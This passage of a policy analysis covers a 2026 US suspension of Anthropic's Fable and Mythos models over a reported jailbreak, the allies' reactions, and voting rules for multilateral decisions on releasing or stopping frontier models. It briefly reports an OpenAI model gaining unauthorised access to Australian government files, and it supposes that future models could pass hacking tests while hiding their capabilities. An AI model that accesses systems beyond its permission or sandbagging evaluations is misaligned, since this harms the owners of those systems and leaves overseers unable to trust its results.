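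The talks resumed, and by Thursday the two sides were working on a way to restore the models and a common method for judging the severity of future jailbreaks, according to Politico. Anthropic proposed changes to Fable, but the NSA and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged them inadequate. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them, a US official told Axios. The Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the White House science office joined the technical discussions. Removing the controls required several agencies to agree, although imposing them had required only one cabinet secretary's signature.

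On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again worldwide the next day.

Fable now had a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. The settlement also inconvenienced ordinary users, because the classifier blocks more harmless programming work than before.

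The formal condition was vague. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic's own list of commitments was much longer. The company promised designated agencies early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how many of these the government had demanded.

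CAISI's opinion of the result is also unclear. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the official said CAISI had rejected the first repairs. Both accounts could be true, since a tester could reasonably admire the safeguards and still want a known weakness fixed.

### The allies at Evian

The models were still off during the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June. The US government does not appear to have warned its allies about the letter. Reconstructions by Axios, Fortune and the Washington Post describe many calls among officials and companies on 11 and 12 June, but none to an allied government. Allies probably learned of the order on the night of Friday 12 June from the press and Anthropic's public statement.

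Bessent and Lutnick, who were behind the order, travelled to Evian with Trump, but the other leaders did not challenge them directly. The National reported that diplomats expected the Europeans to avoid the feud and lobby for recognition as "trusted partners" of the United States. At the working lunch on 17 June, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that because European and American financial systems are connected, both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, met Amodei separately and sat next to him at the lunch, where Amodei reportedly urged the leaders not to splinter in how they regulate AI. Allies also called for cooperation on safety standards, but the Europeans mainly pressed for access and did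 not publicly ask for a vote on the next suspension.

Nobody at Evian defined "trusted partner." The term could mean a country or a company, according to a Reuters report cited by The National. A partner country might expect advance notice of a suspension and a chance to argue against it, whereas a partner company would get access that the Commerce Department could cancel by letter.

The summit produced no agreement on either version. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France had kept the agenda clear of subjects the United States would not engage on, including broad rules for digital technology. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI.

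Nine days later, Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners" again, this time to mean the American organisations on the list. A French engineer could use Mythos again if she worked for one of them, but not if she worked for a bank in Paris. The plan to add foreign organisations to Glasswing, still unfinished in early July, would create a partnership among companies. No public document since then has created a partnership among governments.

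Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of models that can be withdrawn from the global market after launch. He also pointed to the rise of "sovereign AI", systems that a country controls itself.

### GPT-5.6, held back before launch

OpenAI began a 12-day limited release of GPT-5.6 on the day that Mythos partly returned. As with Fable, the worry was that the model might help hackers. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the government also wanted time to finish building its system for testing such models.

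This went far more smoothly, mainly because it happened before anyone had built a product on GPT-5.6. Altman could also tell staff at the outset to hope for a general release a couple of weeks later, which proved about right, whereas Anthropic had no such estimate to give its customers on 12 June. OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials while it waited.

But the government's reasons and standards were no clearer. Axios reported that OpenAI could not see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, so it could not learn from the first case what officials would accept in the second. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers". Kahn (2026), in *Fable and Mythos are back*, complained at the start of July that the government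 still had no transparent rules for future releases. Allies had no more influence over GPT-5.6 than over Fable.

### Which failures could a joint procedure have prevented?

The failure of scope is the one that allies were best placed to prevent. Lutnick's letter treated a British government tester and a Chinese spy alike, since both are foreign persons. An ally involved in the decision would surely have asked for exceptions, at least for government testers and for vetted organisations that were using Mythos to repair their own systems. Such exceptions were practical because Anthropic knew its Mythos customers by name and did not have to guess anyone's nationality. The letter of 26 June did much the same thing for American organisations, two weeks late. Exceptions would have been harder for Fable because it was open to the public.

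Notifying allies would also have been easy. If officials had been required to phone a few allied governments before sending the letter, the calls would have taken minutes, and the officials had more than two and a half hours between their deadline and the letter. An American rule requiring officials to state their reasons would be enough to address Anthropic's complaint that it got 90 minutes and no explanation, so no international remedy is needed for that.

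Officials could have had better evidence if they had consulted the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it was well placed to repeat Amazon's experiment on Fable and a few weaker models and tell Washington whether the results differed. The published accounts do not mention anyone asking it to. A joint procedure could make such second opinions routine, but they would be of little use if a government had already made up its mind. CAISI could also have provided a second opinion, and officials acted even though Commerce's earlier tests had found nothing alarming.

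It would also help to agree in advance on what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure. Governments may not want to adopt a scale from the companies they are judging, but they could agree on their own.

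Proportionality is more difficult. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks remedies between those two extremes. Some such remedies were technically available in June. Anthropic could perhaps have widened Fable's filters for a few days and sent all security questions to a weaker model while engineers studied the report, though this would have annoyed many programmers. A group of governments might have insisted on trying this first. But Lutnick wanted the models offline, and the United States could have ignored the group unless it had bound itself beforehand. A binding promise to consult also carries a risk. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, criminals could have used it while the allies talked.

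A joint procedure could do harm by delaying the restoration of a withdrawn model. Agencies of a single government took 18 days to agree that Fable was safe enough, and requiring approval from London and Brussels as well would hardly have made that faster. Rasser proposes a path to mutual recognition among allies, under which one state would accept another's test as its own instead of starting again. The order also had no end date, so the models stayed off until officials agreed to turn them back on. If it had expired after, say, five days unless the government renewed it, officials would have had to justify keeping Fable offline on the last day of the Evian summit, with allies present.

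## Where do national plans for frontier AI conflict?

By December 2026, almost every government with a large stake in frontier AI had said that humans must stay in control of it. They agreed much less on who may test a new model first and which countries may use it. A good voting rule could settle some of these conflicts, but no rule would settle the others, because a government that lost the vote would gain by ignoring the result.

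### What the main governments want

The United States wants to secure its own models before it shares them. In September 2026, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, Business Standard reported. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the request, and the administration had dropped it by 11 October.

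President Trump also rejects global AI regulation, which he called a "globalist scheme" in September. He has since accepted some limits, so he seems to object less to limits than to letting a large group of countries write them. His new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. In November he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

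China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At their November meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The autumn's agreements fit this view, since neither a channel nor undefined guardrails require inspections or a treaty.

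The EU wants access to American models now but hopes to need them less later. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes European plans for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train and run advanced models, which would probably still depend on chips from American companies such as Nvidia. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government's AI strategy aims to make the country less dependent on others but also calls for international agreements on the misuse of advanced models. The European AI Forum, an industry group, was blunter. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), it demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty two days after the Commerce letter of 12 June. If these plans succeed, Europe will have its own frontier models to release, and European governments may then be less willing to give others a veto over releases.

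Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". His vehicle is the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, and which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he told members of Parliament that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

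- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 or 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is a long wait, given that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about three months. Yet the timetable is very tight for winning over Washington, Beijing and the technology companies, according to a Politico analysis relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

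### The September call and the missing powers

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government published it the next day. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission. The list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

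The statement has three requirements. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

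The signatories did not say what those thresholds are. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates no agency, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this. A threshold based on capability would miss some emergencies. Governments would probably have met under one in April 2026, when Anthropic first offered Mythos, but not on 12 June, when the news was about a gap in Fable's safeguards and the model itself had not changed. The statement also gives governments no power to do anything except talk once they meet.

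The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. They probably do not all doubt the danger. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, all of them except China had signed a statement in Seoul in 2024 accepting that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The American government has changed since then, but the others seem to have had tactical reasons for not signing. Burnham was promoting his own agreement the same week and, as a broker, had some reason not to join one side early.

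France held its own meeting on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain is not on the list, although Burnham took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the US government did not. The six countries promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of test results that are safe to publish. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement.

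### Disagreement about facts

Experts interpret the recent incidents very differently. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models with advanced hacking skills. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Britain's AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" how much AI will speed up AI development, in a letter that Burnham read to MPs, quoted in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

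Two governments that rely on different testers can therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common test would at least give them the same results to argue about, but each government will prefer its own test. Suppose countries X and Y each have a method for measuring how well a model can hack. The table below uses invented numbers, and the first number in each cell shows how well X does and the second how well Y does.

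| | Y uses X's test | Y uses Y's test |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses X's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **X uses Y's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

X would rather use its own test, which its staff know and its companies have prepared for. But if both countries have settled on Y's test, leaving would reduce X's payoff from 2 to 0. The two countries therefore only need to agree on which test to use. They could draw lots, ask a third country for a proposal, or use X's test for hacking and Y's for biology. They need no inspectors or penalties, so the standards that Britain wants to discuss in Miami have a fair chance even among governments that distrust each other.

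### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Now suppose X and Y accept the same test results, which show some danger that better safeguards would reduce in a few months. Each country has a developer ready to launch a model. If both wait, both are safer. A country that waits alone has the worst outcome, because it still faces the danger from the other country's model and its developer loses customers.

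| | Y waits | Y releases |
|---|---|---|
| **X waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **X releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side wants to wait if it can be sure that the other will. Let *q* be the probability, in X's view, that Y waits. Waiting is then worth 3*q* to X on average, and releasing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. X should wait if

3*q* > 1 + *q*,

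which means if *q* is above 50%.

A government that tolerates more risk benefits less from a joint wait. If Y values the joint wait at 2.2 instead of 3, Y will wait only if it is more than 83% sure that X will wait too. If Y values the joint wait at less than 2, Y will release whatever X does.

The remedy is a credible promise to hold back if the other side does. Such a promise can last because a country that breaks it gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. Trump and Xi's guardrails could include one. It could work despite China's resistance to inspection, since anyone can see within hours whether a company has launched a public service. That resistance would be a much bigger problem for a promise to stop training a model or using it internally.

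Companies can't easily make such promises to each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down together but has noted that this might breach antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four of them of colluding in this way. A government-ordered delay should be easier to defend in court.

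### Disagreement about who gains

A promise becomes useless if a single number in the last table changes and a country that releases alone gets 4 instead of 2. The payoff might be higher because the first model on the market wins most of the customers or gives its government a military advantage.

| | Y waits | Y releases |
|---|---|---|
| **X waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **X releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

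X now does better by releasing whether Y waits (4 against 3) or releases (1 against 0), and the same is true for Y. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Chatham House describes the race between the US and China for superintelligence in much the same terms, with the winner gaining an advantage no rival could match. Trump has long argued that regulation would help China take the lead.

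X and Y have to change the payoffs before they decide anything. Suppose they agree that a country that releases alone must give the other 2 units, in money or in early access to the model. Each country then ends up with 2 if only one releases. Waiting is now better whatever the other country does, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the other releases. The agreement still has to be enforceable, and a country that expects its model to give it a decisive military lead may not be deterred by any penalty.

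### What must governments bargain over first?

A joint decision procedure can choose a test or a format for incident reports, since the losing side still prefers to go along. It can also organise a joint delay, provided that each government quickly learns what the other has decided. But if X would gain 4 by releasing alone, it will still be tempted to do so even if ten allies vote against the release.

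Access is the most urgent issue to bargain over. While Washington's September request was in force, British officials could hardly have helped decide on Mythos 5.1, because their own testers had not seen it. Lobbying ended the request, and no technical standard would have helped. Access also affects how freely countries can vote. Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about being cut off from frontier technology. A government with this worry may not dare to vote for suspending an American model. The United States could guarantee in advance that no partner will lose access because of how it votes.

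The tables also assume that both countries have a frontier model to release, which most countries do not. A country without one cannot offer to delay a release, but it can offer customers, good testers or evidence from attacks on its own networks. In return, it may want a share of the revenue or protection from attacks.

Security may be harder to trade. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, fewer foreign governments will be able to order a model's servers disconnected, as Country B could in the Tern example. American officials could then protect the weights more easily, but allies would have one less way to stop a model if Washington refused to act.

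The Manchester Compact does not deal with any of this yet. Its four guardrails cover how developers should behave, but not which countries get a model or who decides in an emergency. This makes the compact easier to sign, but governments would still have to negotiate access afterward.

### Are different national decisions useful?

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. There is a good case for this, because a country that waits can learn from a neighbour's release, while one mistake affects every country if they must all act together. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 was a useful trial of this kind. It led OpenAI to make changes while people elsewhere could keep using the service.

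The Italian trial worked because Italy bore most of the consequences of its own decision. With hacking, much of the harm often falls on other countries. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website, Business Standard reported. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the September call because of cross-border risk, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

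A government that weighs only domestic effects can approve a model that does more harm than good worldwide. Suppose a model brings its home country 10 units of benefit and causes 30 units of harm worldwide, 6 of them at home. The home government approves the model because its own country gains 4 units, even though the world loses 20. The same bias affects decisions to withdraw a model. When the United States shut off Fable and Mythos in June, much of the harm fell on foreign users, and no other government could turn the models back on. Open weights are the extreme case, because once the most permissive government allows a release, the model is available in every country.

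Governments can therefore accept differences on matters such as privacy or children's use of chatbots, where the effects are mostly domestic. They have much stronger reasons to decide together on hacking skills, biological weapons and the release of weights. Even on these issues, some variety in testing is worth keeping, because if all governments use one test and it misses a dangerous skill, they will all make the same mistake. Two institutes could instead examine a model separately, each with some methods of its own, and compare results only when both have finished.

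## How many governments should have to agree?

Two institutes that examine a model separately will sometimes disagree, so their governments need a rule for reaching a joint decision. If more governments must approve a release, fewer dangerous models get out, but more safe ones are held back and decisions take longer. The best number of approvals depends on what the governments are deciding. Publishing a model's weights should require more approvals than launching a hosted model, and a short suspension should require fewer than either.

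### From one approval to five

Suppose five governments each test a new model and vote on whether to release it. Each has an 80% chance of approving a safe model and a 20% chance of approving a dangerous one, and their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the five governments can release the model on its own, the model stays off the market only when all five refuse. They all refuse a safe model with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so a safe model comes out 99.97% of the time. They all refuse a dangerous model with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so at least one government releases it 67.2% of the time. If all five must approve, a safe model comes out 32.8% of the time and a dangerous one 0.03% of the time.

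The rules in between require counting combinations. The probability that exactly *j* of the five governments approve is

C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j),

where *p* is one government's probability of approving and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* governments out of five. If a release takes *k* approvals, its probability is the sum of these terms from *j* = *k* up to 5. For a safe model and three approvals, that is 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277, or 94.2%.

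| Approvals required | Safe model released | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% |

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used the general form of this formula to study how organisations choose projects. They assumed that all members want the same thing and differ only in judgment, and that each member reports only a yes or a no. Under these assumptions, requiring three approvals instead of one prevents more than nine-tenths of the dangerous releases and blocks about 6% of the safe ones. Requiring five prevents nearly all the remaining dangerous releases but blocks two-thirds of the safe ones.

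### The most optimistic government

The 67.2% in the top row is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). If each member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, even if all of them care only about the common good and none is biased.

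In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* actors estimates it with a random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If *V* is negative, an actor makes this mistake when the error is larger than −*V*. With *F* as the probability that an error stays below a given size, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If actors' errors in estimating an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. In a group of five, at least one does so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

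The curse also works in reverse. If each member can block an action, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, which is why unanimity keeps two-thirds of safe models from being released. Frontier AI has both problems. A developer needs only one permissive government to publish weights to the whole world, and in June 2026 a single worried government caused everyone to lose access to Fable.

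Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The actors can pool their evidence, hold a majority vote, or each require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of their model, each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value to be at least 1, although the right threshold for a single actor would be zero.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. They answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on the objection. The objection is a good one for hosted models, where a bold government can try something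 and reverse it, but it is much weaker for open weights.

### Which mistake costs more?

Sah and Stiglitz combine everything that matters about the stakes in a single number, β:

β = (chance of danger × cost of a wrong approval) / (chance of safety × cost of a wrong refusal).

The governments should release the model if their votes favour safety by a factor larger than β. In the example, an approval is four times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (0.8 against 0.2), and a refusal is four times as likely for a dangerous one. An approval and a refusal therefore cancel out, and each remaining approval multiplies the factor by 4. Three approvals against two refusals give a factor of 4, four against one give 4³, or 64, and five against none give 4⁵, or 1,024. Two approvals against three refusals give a factor of ¼.

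In the earlier example, a hosted model does 50 units of harm if governments wrongly approve it, and wrongly holding it back loses 30 units of benefit. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, β is 5/27, or about 0.19, and two approvals out of five are enough. If the governments are slow to suspend models, so that a wrong approval does 200 units of harm, β rises to 0.74 and they should require three. If the developer is about to publish the weights and a wrong approval would do 10,000 units of harm, β is 37 and they should require four. The expected loss is then about 14 units per model, compared with 59 if three approvals are enough and 18 under unanimity. Unanimity does worse than four approvals even here because it blocks so many safe models.

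Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, judged that a single approval works better than a chain of them under the more plausible conditions. That may well be true of business projects, where a bad investment usually loses only the money put into it. Open weights are closer to the subject of Weitzman (2012), *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, which considers cooling the planet with reflective particles, something so cheap that one frightened state could do it for everyone. Weitzman starts from the fact that one of the two mistakes does more harm than the other, and shows that, in a simple model, a supermajority vote leads to the best outcome for the world as a whole.

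A larger group needs more approvals, but from a smaller share of its members. Sah and Stiglitz find that when both errors are equally likely, the threshold should rise by one for every two members added. A group of five that requires four approvals would require 12 if it grew to 21 members, or 57% instead of 80%. In theory, a large group of governments could be nearly as careful as a small one without letting a few members block decisions.

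### Five governments and one test report

These results assume that the governments make mistakes independently, but all five may read the same report from the same institute. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines this problem for Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. The theorem requires votes that depend directly on the truth. In the paper's model, jurors see only a shared body of evidence, so adding more jurors does not help if that evidence is misleading.

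In the five-government example, suppose a single report is right about a model 90% of the time and each government reads it correctly 87.5% of the time. Each government is still right 80% of the time overall, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. But at least three of the five now approve a dangerous model 11.3% of the time instead of 5.8%. All five approve a dangerous model 5.1% of the time instead of 0.03%, which is about 160 times as often, and they approve a safe one only 46% of the time. A hundred governments voting by majority would still approve a dangerous model about 10% of the time, because the report would be wrong that often.

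For open weights, the expected loss under unanimity rises from 18 units to 66, and the other four rules do even worse. Refusing every model would bring an expected loss of only 27 units (90% of 30), so governments that have only this report to go on should not approve any release of weights. A second institute that ran its own tests would probably help far more than a sixth voter. Governments negotiating a joint procedure should therefore worry less about the number of votes and more about the number of separate sources of evidence behind them.

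### How long does agreement take?

An approval chain can run in series, with each government starting its review when the previous one finishes, or in parallel, with all of them starting at once. Suppose the length of a review follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three days, so a review that has already lasted a week is no more likely to end tomorrow than one that began this morning. If all five governments approve, a chain in series takes 5 × 3 = 15 days on average.

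With five reviews running at once, the first result arrives after 3/5 of a day on average. Four reviews are then still running, so the next result takes another 3/4 of a day, and so on. The average wait for all five is

3 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 6.9 days.

The last government alone accounts for three of these days. If three approvals are enough, the sum stops after the third term, and the wait is 2.4 days. If one government never answers, the other four still deliver three approvals in 3.25 days on average, whereas unanimity would never be reached. The time saved would be smaller if review lengths were more predictable. If every review took exactly three days, both parallel rules would take three days.

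Reviewing in series does save work, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, because the first refusal ends the process. In the example, governments would carry out an average of 1.25 reviews of a dangerous model instead of five. That saving matters to a company that screens thousands of proposals. But governments have only a few frontier models to judge each year, so the lost days probably matter more than the extra reviews.

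Bargaining between governments adds to the delay from reviews. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, describe a tradeoff. When more members must agree, each faces less risk that the others will impose a harmful decision on it, and under unanimity this risk is zero. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, and the difficulty grows steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. Under a four-of-five rule, if one government demanded cheap chips in return for its approval, the other four could go ahead without it. Under unanimity, they would have to meet its demand or abandon the decision.

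The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock argue in their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would always be best if bargaining took no time or effort. If that time and effort were the only concern, the group should let one member decide everything, according to their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They see nothing special about a simple majority. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity where a decision could hurt them badly. Their example is American zoning rules, which may require almost all nearby owners to accept a change in land use.

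Their argument also helps explain which governments would join such a group. A government will hand over a decision only if it expects to do better than by deciding alone. It fears being outvoted if the threshold is low and expects prolonged haggling if the threshold is high. The range of acceptable thresholds may be narrow for the United States, which has already shown that it can suspend a model within hours.

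### Rules that nobody can change

Governments must also agree on standing rules, such as how long to test each model. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a "veto player" as any person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

Governments' views often matter more than their number. Suppose governments now test every model for 40 days, and each will accept any change that brings the period closer to its own ideal. Country A would like 10 days and country B 30. A accepts anything below 40 days and B anything between 20 and 40, so they can settle on a period between 20 and 40. Giving a veto to a country that wants 20 days makes no difference, because its ideal lies between those of A and B. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional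 Analysis*, calls this the absorption rule. But giving a veto to a country that wants 50 days rules out any change. A group could therefore add several like-minded governments with little effect on its ability to agree, yet become deadlocked after admitting a single outlier.

Tsebelis cites the European Union as evidence. Its ministers normally decided by unanimity until a treaty signed in the 1980s introduced qualified majority voting. Within five years, they had passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market. The voting rule surely helped, but the governments had also just committed to completing that market. Tsebelis adds that whether stability is good or bad depends on what it preserves.

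Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, argues in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) that unanimity can be excellent for a single agreement but harmful for a permanent arrangement. Each government can refuse to join, so the initial deal has to benefit all of them. Once they have joined, the old policy continues unless they all agree to change it. The policy gets worse as circumstances change, but a single member that still benefits from it can keep it in place.

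His main example is the European Community's farm policy. The members guaranteed prices far above world market prices, and farmers produced surpluses. Spending on the guarantees rose from about 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany paid much of the bill but had itself insisted on the high prices. The members made only modest reforms in 1984, when the money was running out and Britain's possible exit was putting pressure on the others.

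A joint AI procedure could fall into the same trap. Suppose five governments agree in 2027 on a test of hacking skills, and by 2028 models can pass it while hiding what they can do. A government whose own developer does well on the old test could block a better one. The founding agreement could prevent this by giving every test an expiry date. A test would then lapse unless members renewed it, which would favour those who want to update it. Members should also keep the right to act at home. Scharpf warns that governments in a joint system may lose the power to deal with a problem alone, even when the group cannot agree.

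A formal majority rule may not be enough to avoid the trap. Scharpf found that small groups of governments tend to drift towards unanimity even when their rules do not require it, because each would rather give up some victories than be outvoted on something vital. They do better when they treat a decision as a shared problem instead of a bargain, which is easier when they feel vulnerable to the same threat. A serious attack on several countries' banks might create that feeling, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

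### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it?

A veto over release and a right to suspend both let one government keep a model from users, but a suspension interrupts a service that people already depend on. It also has to happen quickly, often while only one country has seen the evidence.

Suppose any of five governments can stop a hosted model, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month. The chance that nobody raises a false alarm is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so governments would wrongly stop the model in 9.6% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false stop is about 70%. If two governments must agree, the monthly chance falls to 0.4% and the yearly chance to 4.5%.

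Requiring more governments to agree means missing more real dangers. If each of five governments independently has an even chance of noticing an attack on the first day, the chance that at least one notices is 97%. The chance is 81% for at least two and 50% for at least three. In the Tern example, only Country C had the victims and the logs, so waiting for a second country to notice would have meant waiting for the thieves to strike there too.

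Governments can get most of the benefits of both rules by limiting how long one of them can keep a model off. If each false stop lasts 18 days, as the June suspension did, users lose an average of 1.7 days a month under the one-government rule. If a stop lasts three days unless other governments extend it, they lose only 0.3 days. Three days should be enough for a second institute to repeat an experiment like Amazon's on Fable. The second government should do more than read the first one's report, because otherwise a misleading report would cause two false alarms.

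After the three days, a majority could decide whether to restart the model. If the five governments judge a restart as accurately as they judged the release, a safe model comes back 32.8% of the time when all five must approve and 94.2% of the time when three are enough. The rule could require three votes to restart the model or three votes to keep it off. Both versions give the same result when all five governments vote, but they give opposite results when two reviews are late and the other three governments split two to one. In that case, a hosted model should probably come back, because governments can stop it again if new evidence appears.

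If any one government can stop a model and a majority can restart it, a government that loses the vote could stop the model again the next morning. Bostrom and colleagues mention the danger of a wasteful struggle when parties can undo each other's actions. The simplest protection is to let each government stop the model only once on the same evidence.

Blocking an open-weight model is useful mainly before its weights are published. One government could have the right to delay a release for two weeks, after which four of the five would have to approve it. If the votes are late, the model should stay unpublished.

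### Do governments vote on the evidence?

The calculations assume that each government votes according to its own test results. But under unanimity, a government's vote can change the outcome only if the other four have approved, so a clever government would also consider what those approvals imply. Together they multiply the odds that the model is safe by 4⁴, or 256, and a bad result in the government's own test reduces this factor to 64. If β is 37, as for the open weights, the government should approve the model despite its own bad result. If all five reason this way, they may release a model that every one of them has found dangerous.

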